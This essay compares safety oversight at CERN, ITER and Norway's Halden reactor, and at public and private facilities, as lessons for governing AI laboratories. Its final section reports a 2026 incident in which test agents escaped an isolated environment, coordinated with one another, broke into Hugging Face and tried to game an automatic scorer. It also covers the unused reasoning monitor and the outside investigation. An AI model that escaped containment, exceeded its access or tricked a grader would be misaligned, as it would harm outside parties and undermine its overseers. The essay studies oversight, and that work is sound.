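No competitor could have built a machine to overtake the LHC during the repair. *Recovering and lessons learned from LHC (Large Hadron Collider) incident (Sept. 2008)* (Bordry, 2011) dates the first studies for the LHC to 1982 and its approval to 1994, and the United States had given up its own larger collider. CERN took 14 months to restart the LHC, and an AI laboratory that stopped for that long would lose its lead to any rival less than 14 months behind.

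CERN had one rival in the search for the Higgs boson, the Tevatron, an older collider at Fermilab near Chicago. In early 2009, Fermilab physicists put their chance of seeing the Higgs first at 50% or better. CERN kept to its cautious schedule anyway, but this was less of a risk than the rivalry suggests. Even at half energy, LHC collisions had 7,000 GeV, about three and a half times as much as the Tevatron's 1,960 GeV, so CERN could slow down and still expect to find the Higgs first.

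The Tevatron's closure also suggests that competition is not the only reason projects hurry. In January 2011 the US government declined to fund three more years of running. CERN postponed its repair later that month, knowing that its only competitor would soon stop, and the Tevatron closed that September. Some competition remained because the Tevatron's physicists were still analysing their data, but the prospect of a great discovery was probably enough by itself to make CERN delay the repair, and an AI laboratory with a monopoly would still face that temptation.

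CERN's stable funding also mattered. Its member states pay yearly contributions in proportion to their national income, and its council plans spending several years ahead, so CERN could go a year without collisions and still be funded. Fermilab, by contrast, depended on annual votes in Congress and had put staff on unpaid leave in 2008 after a budget cut. However, Mangano's remark about governments waiting to close CERN suggests that not all of its physicists felt secure, and if managers shared that fear, they slowed down despite it.

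CERN and Fermilab both published their results, and many physicists worked on experiments at both laboratories. If Fermilab had found the Higgs boson first, CERN would have lost the credit but still learned the result. CERN was also open about the accident. It published an interim report within four weeks and made the presentations from the February workshop public, so its managers would have found it hard to restart at full energy against their engineers' advice.

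The other reason is self-interest. A second failure would have wrecked CERN's machine and delayed its work by at least another year, whereas people outside the laboratory had little to fear from a melted joint. The recovery is therefore good evidence that an intergovernmental body can be patient in protecting its own equipment, but weaker evidence about how it would handle dangers that fall mainly on outsiders.

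CERN can still pause the LHC for years because no other collider can reach its energies in the meantime. At the end of June 2026 it shut the LHC down for an upgrade that will replace 1.2 km of magnets and other components, according to Banks (2026), in *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has 'exceeded every expectation'*. The shutdown will last four years, according to Digital Journal's *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade* (2026). The upgrade is meant to produce more collisions, not to improve safety.

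### What France and Switzerland can inspect

No regulator ordered CERN to slow down, and probably none could have. CERN's site straddles the border between France and Switzerland, and treaties protect it from interference by either state. The agreement with Switzerland, *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), bars Swiss officials from entering without the director-general's consent. It also protects CERN's property from search and seizure, and gives CERN immunity from legal action unless the CERN council or its delegate waives that immunity. These privileges exist to stop any one member state from controlling the laboratory.

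CERN is therefore in a different position from ITER, the international fusion project in France, which must follow French nuclear safety law. Roy (2007), a CERN engineer, noted that CERN is not a "basic nuclear installation", the category subject to France's strictest nuclear rules. France's nuclear safety authority still took part in licensing the LHC under an agreement from 2000, and Swiss officials followed the process closely. This oversight did not catch the bad joint, though inspectors concerned with radiation would have had little reason to examine the soldering.

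By then CERN had three separate agreements with its host states, two with France and one with Switzerland, so different rules applied to different parts of the same machine. In a paper for its council, CERN (2010) argued that a single technical installation needed one set of rules. CERN, France and Switzerland signed a joint agreement that November (*Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française*, 2010), and it came into force in September 2011.

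Under the 2010 agreement, CERN writes its own rules on radiation and safety. The French and Swiss authorities then certify that the rules give people the same level of protection as national law would, taking CERN's operating needs into account. The parties meet at least twice a year. Inspectors can visit the site, but CERN must agree to the dates and topics in advance. The agreement allows extra visits "if circumstances so dictate" but does not give inspectors a right to arrive unannounced. After each visit the authorities send a letter, and CERN must answer any requests in it.

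The authorities have some real power to refuse. They can decline to certify a rule, and CERN needs their permits to move radioactive material into or out of either country. CERN must also report significant events immediately, but the agreement defines these using the international scale for nuclear events, so a helium release like the one in 2008, which involved no radioactivity, might not qualify.

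The agreement is weakest on stopping the machine, because it does not give inspectors the power to order a stop. Each government keeps its right to take "appropriate measures" for its security, which may include asking CERN to suspend operation. If CERN refused, a dispute about what the agreement means would go to the president of CERN's council, possibly to the council itself, and then to an arbitrator.

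Switzerland may have a stronger power in an emergency. The 1955 agreement provides that nothing in it affects the Swiss government's right to take all useful precautions for the country's security. The government could argue that this overrides even the ban on entering the site. But it would have to treat the collider as a threat to national security, a much more drastic step than a regulator's order to switch off a machine until someone has checked it. In practice CERN would probably comply with a request, since it relies on France and Switzerland to dispose of its radioactive waste and both vote on its council.

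Oversight under the agreement continues. In its report for 2025, the French nuclear safety authority, now called ASNR, described CERN as "not directly subject to Swiss or French regulations" but obliged to follow best practice. French and Swiss inspectors made two joint visits that year. They examined CERN's emergency management, including a response exercise, and the systems that keep people out of areas with a radiation risk. They found the practices satisfactory.

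## ITER and the Halden reactor

French inspectors can stop work at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, a power they do not clearly have over CERN's collider. In January 2022 they refused to let ITER start assembling the core of the machine. Norway's nuclear regulator also had authority over the research reactor at Halden, which had hosted a multinational safety programme since 1958. Staff there deceived foreign customers about their tests for years, and the regulator found out only in 2019, after the reactor had closed.

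### A reactor made of contributed parts

ITER's goal is to produce 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating. Its reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine gas hot enough for nuclei to fuse. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev launched the project in 1985. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

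ITER's members contribute mostly components. Bécoulet (2023) put these contributions in kind at 80–90% of the total, with Europe providing about 45% of the project and each of the other members about 9%. Every member has a domestic agency that orders parts from manufacturers, and the ITER Organization, the central body in France, assembles them. This lets governments spend the money on their own industries. Europe's agency alone has signed contracts worth more than €6 billion since 2007, according to Fusion for Energy's *Addressing ITER's great challenges*.

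The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, shows how this arrangement divided responsibility for quality. Europe was originally to make seven of the vessel's nine sectors and South Korea two, but the split later became five and four. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* describes how the contractors used different techniques and worked to different tolerances, while the ITER Organization had to make the pieces fit. Any change to one component affected others and led to long negotiations between the organisation, the members and their suppliers, at a cost of tens of millions of euros.

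A domestic agency has good reason to deliver its part on time and within its own budget, but if the part fits poorly, much of the burden falls on the people who assemble the machine. Having members contribute money instead of parts would not have prevented every defect. CERN's members contribute money, and manufacturers still supplied CERN with magnets that had bad internal joints. But a buyer that holds the contracts can set one standard for every supplier, which the ITER Organization could not easily do.

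ITER's founding agreement requires an outside assessment of its management every two years. The 2013 assessment took place six years after the project formally began and was led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported that his team warned the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The team called for a new director-general and for cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. According to Fusion Power Associates, it also recommended a realistic schedule and told ITER to instil a nuclear safety culture.

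ITER (2014) announced that the ITER Council, which represents the member governments, had approved reforms in response to every recommendation. But the Council let only its own members and a few senior managers read the assessment. Its chair, Bob Iotti, told Science (2014) that outsiders might have interpreted the project as "a major failure". Most of the staff who were supposed to adopt the new safety culture therefore couldn't read the criticism until *The New Yorker* published a leaked summary. In January 2016 the French nuclear safety authority, then called ASN, acknowledged ITER's efforts to build such a culture and monitor contractors better, according to ITER's *Regulator notes efforts on safety culture*.

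### Why French safety law applies

The ITER Organization has legal immunities similar to CERN's, but its members made an exception for safety. Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the organisation to "observe applicable laws and regulations of the Host state" on matters including nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, occupational health and the environment.

ITER will use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and neutrons from the fusion reactions will make the surrounding structure radioactive. An accident would mainly threaten people in France. French law therefore treats the organisation as a nuclear operator and its reactor as a basic nuclear installation, a category that does not apply to CERN. Unlike the Department of Energy at American weapons sites, ITER cannot approve its own work.

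France authorised the ITER installation by decree in November 2012. A year later the French nuclear regulator, ASN, set conditions, including several hold points. At a hold point the operator must stop until ASN has examined its evidence and agreed that work may continue.

### The refusal of January 2022

On 1 February 2021, ITER asked for permission to begin assembling the tokamak. ASN had a year to decide, and its chairman, Bernard Doroszczuk, refused on 25 January 2022. The refusal letter (ASN, 2022) gave three kinds of reasons.

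ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum the installation had to be designed to handle. Its radiation maps did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time. ITER had not shown that workers in rooms next to the nuclear buildings would be safe, and it had not finished designing the shielding. It had also reported that it was unsure how much radioactive material from fission an accident could release.

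The tokamak building stands on a concrete slab 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick, which rests on earthquake bearings. ITER had changed the design without updating the weights in its structural model. The model also left out damage ITER knew about, such as places where the slab had come away from its bearings. It did not cover the most extreme earthquake ITER had to consider, or certain combinations of loads, such as heat together with the pressure from a total release of helium.

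The first two sectors of ITER's vessel to arrive were the wrong shape, so ITER could not guarantee that its methods for welding them together and inspecting the welds would work. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) notes that the vessel is also the first barrier against a release of radioactive material, which made this a nuclear safety issue. NEI reported that the distortion occurred when manufacturers welded each D-shaped sector together from four segments. The distortion changed the joints between sectors enough to obstruct the automated welding tools. A third sector had the same fault.

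ITER had to settle the first two problems together, because extra shielding would protect workers better but put more weight on the slab. ASN recognised that protecting workers and limiting the load might conflict. If they did, it wanted ITER to explain what it would do and how that would affect the way it could run the reactor.

ASN told ITER to carry out a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and then apply again with a finalised design. In the meantime, it urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on the misshapen sectors.

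ITER's public account was much milder. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), then ITER's head of safety and quality, described the letter as a request for "some further clarifications" and wrote that it had not affected the schedule. Perrier explained that the hold point prevented staff from welding the first two sectors together, the step ITER considered irreversible, but that they would still lower the first sector into the assembly pit within weeks. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* repeated the phrase about clarifications, so readers of the trade press could easily have missed that ASN wanted a new application.

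ITER lowered the sector into the pit. The American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023) reports that by January 2023 ITER staff were undoing some of the assembly to make repairs. Perrier was right that the step was reversible, but ITER would have avoided some of this work by taking ASN's advice.

### What former staff alleged

Michel Claessens ran ITER's communications from 2011 until March 2015, when Bernard Bigot ended the appointment 23 days after becoming director-general. In *ITER*, Claessens (2021) accused Bigot's management of silencing or dismissing people who spoke honestly about the project's problems, and later added testimony from other current and former staff.

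A nuclear expert at ITER talked frankly to a journalist about safety and then learned from the monthly list of departing colleagues that she had been dismissed. Another person wrote that ITER had fired three people for refusing to install untested components that could endanger maintenance workers. Two specialists in beryllium, a metal whose dust can cause an incurable lung disease, resigned. The design at the time lined the reactor with about 12 tonnes of it. The specialists warned of more than a hundred possible cases of the disease if ITER did not control the risk, and accused its managers of "intended neglect". One of the specialists had prepared a presentation on the danger for senior management, but her superior disagreed with the draft and wanted to present it himself.

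Claessens had lost a job at ITER, and many of the witnesses were anonymous. Some of the claims have no outside confirmation, including one that ITER cancelled most fire protection in its nuclear buildings without telling ASN. Others are better supported. The report cites ASN's July 2021 finding that some welders' qualification certificates were false. It also says that errors in the thick concrete wall around the tokamak had made the wall 30% less protective than planned. In December 2021 IRSN, the institute that gives ASN technical advice, said it could not tell whether ITER's proposed remedies were feasible or would work. ASN's letter then raised concerns about the shielding and the misshapen sectors. The technical allegations that an outside body could check were therefore fairly well supported, which makes the claims about fear more credible but does not prove them.

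ITER had also misled the public about energy. It said in a July 2020 press release that the plant's heat would translate to about 200 MW of electricity, enough for 200,000 homes, but did not mention that running ITER would take 300 MW, which would leave a deficit of about 100 MW. In October 2021 ITER acknowledged to the newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* that its systems would consume more energy than the reaction produced.

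The legal arrangement made it risky for staff to speak up. Article 14 does not place employment under French law. Staff take disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which in 2018 ruled in favour of a head of personnel whom ITER had dismissed. Staff who lose their jobs cannot claim French unemployment benefit. ASN could inspect the machine but could not protect the jobs of staff who might report problems to it.

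Bigot died in 2022, and his successor, Pietro Barabaschi, promised to be more honest about setbacks. "The more you decorate the truth, the harder it will eventually hit you back," Barabaschi said, according to Science|Business' *Stop fusion energy hype*. ITER removed a claim of "unlimited" energy from its website. Claessens was partly reconciled with the project and said its management was no longer hiding the difficulties.

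### Repairs, new schedule and budget cuts

Like the vessel sectors, the thermal shield, which fits closely around the vessel, was defective and needed new cooling pipes. The American Nuclear Society reported that ITER had announced the problems in late November 2022, more than a year after first detecting them. Barabaschi said there was "no scandal here", and ITER called such faults common in first-of-a-kind machines. That is a reasonable defence of the faults, but it doesn't justify the delay in explaining them. In February 2022, Perrier had said only that the sectors had "limited" deviations that required adjustments to the welding.

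Barabaschi was franker with a European Parliament committee in late 2023. According to Fusion for Energy, he acknowledged poor-quality components, cost overruns and a loss of trust with the French nuclear authorities. He also said that an over-optimistic schedule with unachievable goals had demotivated staff. ITER had planned to begin experiments in 2016, and in 2021 the official date was still 2025. That year its website listed the cost as €22 billion, while Claessens put it at about €41 billion.

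ITER adopted a new schedule in 2024 and has so far stayed ahead of it. In July 2026 it installed the sixth of nine modules, each containing a vessel sector, almost six months early. On 25 and 26 November staff lowered the seventh, which weighs 1,400 tonnes, between two others with less than 5 cm to spare on each side (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). They expect to install the last two by the middle of 2027. Twelve robots must then weld the sectors into a ring without distorting it (Hochwarth, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, 2026). So in late 2026 ITER had not yet begun the welding, which was the step it understood the hold point to cover.

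In April 2026 the French regulator exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules derived from fission reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* explains that pressure is the main load on parts of a fission reactor, while the main load on ITER's vessel is electromagnetic. Barabaschi said the change was very important for the project's progress and would help settle how large a weld defect inspectors can accept. The technical reason is sound and the regulator still oversees the vessel's nuclear safety, so the exemption is weak evidence that the regulator gave way to a late and expensive project. Some of a regulator's existing rules will not fit the first machine of its kind.

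A lack of money has become a more serious threat to ITER than regulation. In November 2025 the members noted that the project was ahead of schedule, but by June 2026 the ITER Council was planning for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of ITER's income. The Council ordered job cuts and postponed work on about twenty systems. CERN's steadier funding had allowed it to wait for repairs, whereas ITER's members could leave the project short of money even when it was doing well.

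Renouveau & Démocratie (2026), a union for European Union staff, criticised how ITER carried out the cuts. The council had made dismissal cheaper just before the cuts began. Staff who received notice on 22 July had five working days to respond, and ITER did not tell them which post it was abolishing until after the deadline. The union also objected to a message of 31 July in which, it said, Barabaschi repeatedly mentioned disciplinary proceedings and forbade staff to disclose the circumstances of the dismissals. The union was campaigning against the cuts and may have described the message unfavourably. But if its account is right, ITER was again giving staff a reason to keep quiet, shortly before welding was due to start.

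### The Halden reactor and its customers

The Norwegian state founded the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in 1948 to develop nuclear power. IFE, now an independent foundation, owned and ran the Halden reactor. From 1958 the reactor hosted a joint research programme under the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Researchers fitted fuel and materials with instruments and measured how they behaved in the reactor. Engineers elsewhere used the results to check the computer programs that predict what fuel will do in an accident, according to NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*. False data from Halden could therefore have affected safety in many countries.

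IFE also sold tests to individual companies under confidential contracts. It closed the reactor in 2018 and, while reorganising the following spring, interviewed staff about moving old results to a new database. Some staff said the data from certain projects could not be trusted. IFE hired an investigation firm, Kvamme Associates, which worked until June 2021. The firm examined eight projects for seven customers and found misconduct in five projects for four customers.

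DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024), the Norwegian nuclear regulator's report on the affair, describes two methods of deception. The first was to alter the data. An instrument in the reactor produced a voltage V, and IFE's software converted it into a temperature or pressure with a formula f. For some projects, somebody added a hidden step g that changed the voltage first:

- correct result = f(V)
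- result sent to the customer = f(g(V))

For example, if a contract required 300°C and the rig reached only 290°C, a suitable g could make the records show 300°C. Ordinary users of the software could not see the extra step, and IFE did not document it the way it documented normal conversions. The control room used different software, so the reactor's operators still saw the true readings. The original voltages also survived, which later allowed investigators to reconstruct the real results.

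The second method was to change the apparatus without telling the customer. The affected work included:

- a test for the Canadian company AECL, in which IFE reversed the direction of flow and left it reversed from 1995 to 2016
- a test for Mitsubishi, with altered temperature data from July 1999 to November 2002
- tests for Hitachi, in which IFE changed data to hide faulty equipment

The fourth case concerned the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American body that does research for power companies. IFE was supposed to simulate water leaking through a tiny crack in a fuel rod, using valves no more than 50 mm from the fuel. The valves in the first test failed within weeks. According to notes from the investigation, which Sneve (2020) of DSA sent to American regulators, IFE ran the second test with ordinary valves in the reactor hall, about 16 metres away, so the water no longer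 reached the fuel as it would through a real crack. Staff allegedly made two sets of drawings, one for the customer and one showing what they had built. The notes were preliminary, but DSA confirmed in its final report that IFE moved a valve without telling a customer and kept two sets of drawings in at least one case.

IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* places the misconduct between 1995 and 2003. Those dates fit the altered data but leave out most of the 21 years in which AECL's test ran with the flow reversed.

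The motive was money. IFE was in financial difficulty in the early 1990s and depended on its large customers. Admitting that a test had gone wrong could mean rebuilding the equipment, paying compensation or losing the contract. The investigators found that one person had been instrumental, but DSA learned that some managers at the time had taken part or known about it. The environmental group Bellona (2020) reports that Kristin Elise Frogg of DSA said IFE had first presented the matter as research fraud and that it later proved to have been "planned, manipulated and well hidden".

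### Why the partner countries did not notice

Customers received finished results rather than raw voltages, and their drawings matched their orders. Because the contracts were confidential, a company could not easily compare its results with other companies' results. The governments in the OECD programme had no part in these contracts.

The investigators found no misconduct in the OECD programme, and thought this was because its results were open to all the participating countries. The comparison is useful because the same institute did both the OECD work and the contract work in the same reactor. But the evidence doesn't fully support IFE's statement that there had been "no irregularities" in the programme, because the experts checked only a sample of experiments. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5% of the experiments were false and the experts checked 20 at random, they would have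 had a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of missing every false one. They improved their odds by choosing experiments similar to those in the affected contracts, and they found nothing in interviews or emails either. Openness may have deterred cheating, but there was also less to gain from cheating because no single customer could demand its money back.

Secrecy continued after the discovery. Three of the four customers told IFE that the false results had not affected safety, because they had not used them or because the results mattered little. The fourth had still not answered when DSA finished its report in October 2024, five years after it began. DSA refused to name the American customer, but Roald Ramsdal, a journalist for the Norwegian magazine *Teknisk Ukeblad*, identified it as EPRI after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released documents that DSA had withheld.

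The Commission said it was confident that the American project had no implications for safety. But Ramsdal (2022), in *Haldenreaktorens hemmelige kunde i USA*, found that EPRI was still advertising a report on the test for $95,000 in 2021. Published diagrams showed valves inside the reactor, and other researchers had cited the test, including in a handbook on managing failed fuel. Japan's regulator was much more open, publishing letters from Mitsubishi and Hitachi and discussing the case at a public meeting. The letters showed that engineers had used the Mitsubishi data in developing tests for the strength of ageing reactor vessels, though the Japanese safety assessments did not seem significantly affected.

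Nobody faced trial. IFE reported the case to Norway's economic crime authority in 2020, and DSA did so in 2024. According to IFE's *Økokrim dismisses formal complaint*, prosecutors dismissed both complaints, mainly because too much time had probably passed.

### What the regulators caught and missed

ITER had itself found some of the problems listed in ASN's letter. It had reported the uncertainty about fission products and measured the misshapen sectors. ASN's contribution was to refuse permission until ITER had dealt with the problems. In the Soviet Union before Chernobyl, no one outside the ministries had such a power. ASN used it against a project that brought France prestige and that the French government had wanted to host.

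ASN used that power late, however. In 2014 it had let ITER pour the concrete slab beneath the tokamak on condition that ITER later prove the slab could carry the load. By 2022 ITER still hadn't proved this and had put up a building on the slab, so any solution had to suit a foundation that ITER could hardly replace. ASN's inspections at the site also came too late to prevent faults in components that manufacturers had already made in other countries.

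DSA and its predecessor missed the deception at Halden for more than twenty years. IFE's safety report did not describe individual experiments in detail, and the regulator relied on IFE to make sure they were safe. Norwegian law required IFE to submit changes that could affect safety, but IFE did not submit its changes to the experiments. In 1997 one of the altered experiments leaked contaminated water. The leak released iodine-131 equal to 5.7% of the yearly limit, compared with about 0.02% in a normal year. Staff were also exposed to extra radiation while they dismantled the equipment. DSA found no sign that IFE had reported the leak.

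A hold point would have helped with the altered apparatus, because IFE would have had to show the regulator each experiment before starting it. It would have done little about the altered data, because a nuclear regulator is mainly concerned with whether a reactor might harm people, and Halden's operators were running theirs on true readings. The customers had to check the results themselves, but they did not have the raw data. Governments that rely on an AI laboratory's own safety tests would be in a similar position unless their inspectors could see the original records and repeat some of the tests.

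DSA also concluded that IFE had a weak safety culture, because employees spoke up only after the experiments had ended. IFE's president, Nils Morten Huseby, disagreed and said the reports showed that staff trusted their employer. Both could be right about different periods, since most of the misconduct was old and IFE investigated it promptly in 2019. Huseby also said that "this would not have happened today". In March 2026, though, DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2026) recorded six new breaches in IFE's safety management at its other nuclear site, Kjeller.

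## How private operators compare, in older industries and in AI

Staff at Halden deceived customers to keep contracts, and private companies face the same temptation. The likelihood-ratio test also requires the accident rate at private companies. Serious accidents are rare, so researchers have instead counted smaller failures at large numbers of similar sites.

### Public and private facilities under the same laws

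*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares government-owned and private American facilities that do the same work under the same environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, it covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covers 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these.

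Public and private facilities may differ in ways other than ownership, so Konisky and Teodoro's statistical models also controlled for the state, the year, past violations and penalties, and local poverty and unemployment. The outcome in each clean-air model was whether a facility was in violation at some point in a year. In the drinking-water models, it was the number of violations, with health and monitoring violations counted separately. A utility commits a health violation if its water is too contaminated or it fails to treat the water properly, and a monitoring violation if it fails to test the water or report on it as the law requires. A utility that draws from a dirty river may struggle to avoid health violations, so monitoring violations are better evidence about management.

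| Type of violation | Increase at public facilities, as reported | Public-to-private ratio implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 9% | 1.15 (odds) |
| Serious or persistent breach of clean-air rules | 20% | 1.3 (odds) |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% | 1.6 (number) |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% | 1.7 (number) |

The reported increases come from a worked example. Konisky and Teodoro calculated how many extra violations the model predicts for a public facility in a typical state, and compared that with the average for all facilities. The ratios in the last column follow directly from the models' coefficients:

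ratio = e^(coefficient for public ownership).

The coefficient for health violations is 0.48, and e^0.48 is about 1.6, so the model predicts that a public utility will commit about 60% more health violations than a private one with the same measured characteristics. The worked example gives a lower figure because it uses a state where the model predicts few violations under either kind of owner.

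All four differences are statistically significant, but none is large. A single violation at a public facility would be weak evidence that public ownership makes violations more likely, with a likelihood ratio of less than two to one.

The results on penalties are more mixed. When power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine public ones than private ones, but about equally likely to take some kind of action, which could be as mild as a warning. Public water utilities were about three percentage points less likely than private ones to face formal action, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro counted this as support for their theory because their data covered nearly every large utility. But they acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that complete data do not rule out chance, so this result is better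 treated as inconclusive.

Their explanation is political. A private company can often pass the cost of obeying a rule on to its customers, while the manager of a public agency has to ask politicians for the money. Penalties also work less well on governments. A fine on a public agency takes money from the people the regulator is meant to protect, and no regulator could threaten to put the US Navy out of business. An agency may also have allies who can change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over its Tellico Dam and then got an exemption from Congress.

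This explanation would apply to a laboratory owned by several governments, but the evidence comes from much smaller organisations. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities, and local utilities have little in common with a project like ITER. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air analysis to every type of large facility, public ownership no longer made a statistically significant difference. An earlier study of drinking-water violations by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) had concluded that public and private utilities differed little. Konisky and Teodoro replied that, after allowing for differences in method, its detailed results broadly agreed with their own.

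Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, likewise found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, and that the Energy Department's nuclear sites had the country's worst hazardous waste problems. They warned, however, that the data were too poor for a full comparison of the two sectors. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), governments could give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply, as an alternative to selling facilities to private owners.

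### Reactors sold into competitive markets

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

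Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not:

effect of the sale = (change at sold reactors) − (change at unsold reactors).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that incidents fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at unsold ones. The estimated effect of a sale would be −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2 incidents a year. Subtracting the change at unsold reactors removes improvements that every reactor shared, such as better equipment or stricter inspection.

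Hausman examined several measures of safety and found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. Hausman was more cautious in a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, writing that safety had not worsened and might have improved. The likely reason is that an independent producer earns nothing from a reactor that is shut down, so its managers have a strong motive to avoid incidents that would stop it running.

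The method assumes that without the sales, both groups of reactors would have followed the same trend. If buyers preferred badly run reactors that were easy to improve, some of the gain might have happened without the sales. Hausman also noted that the reactors were ageing and some might become unprofitable, which could weaken the incentive to look after them.

Hausman's study compares two ways of paying for electricity, so it isn't evidence that private owners are safer than public ones, though it is sometimes taken that way. Private companies owned most of the reactors both before and after the sales, and the same federal regulator inspected both groups. The study does show that the desire for profit can favour safety when an accident would cost the owner money. Like CERN's care for its magnets, this is weak evidence about dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, or about disasters too rare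 to appear in the data.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the private company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had strong financial reasons to prevent the accident of March 2011. In 2002 it had admitted falsifying safety inspection records at its reactors. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach about 15.7 metres at Fukushima, where the defences allowed for about 6 metres. Managers doubted the estimate and asked a civil engineering society to study the matter, but did not strengthen the defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. The regulator belonged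 to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as Soviet inspectors had belonged to the ministry that designed reactors. Chernobyl was state-owned and Fukushima was private, but at both plants engineers had found the danger years earlier and no independent regulator made anyone act on it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Private companies built nearly all of the leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The best-documented failure of their safety controls came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some of its product safeguards because it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

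Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had got into the company's servers, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity, and on 20 July staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn of the attack.

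OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to a security test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down and blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.

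The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after staff decided to let the test continue.

These were precursors, like the water in Luca Parmitano's helmet a week before he nearly drowned. In both cases people dealt with the immediate problem and resumed work before they understood its cause. The OpenAI leaders who handled the problem on 5 July also did not know that the agents had been communicating with one another, or why that mattered, although others in the company did. At Chernobyl the state had kept similar knowledge from the operators, but OpenAI's staff missed it even though no policy kept it from them.

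OpenAI had a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The test also encouraged misbehaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

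Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it stopped the test, then shut down all work involving the responsible family of models, and on 25 July ended training of the main one. It also paused part of the training of models that it did intend to release. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote that the work had caused significant costs and delays. A private company in a race can therefore stop, at least after an embarrassing public failure. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff on call on 27 June had needed no such proof to let the test continue.

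### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. METR concluded from their written reasoning that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

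METR had generous access by industry standards. It received about 1,300 records of agents' work and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. But OpenAI set the questions and the dates, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR found that OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions without disclosing the removal. The investigators also admitted that some of their wording and redactions reflected a worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

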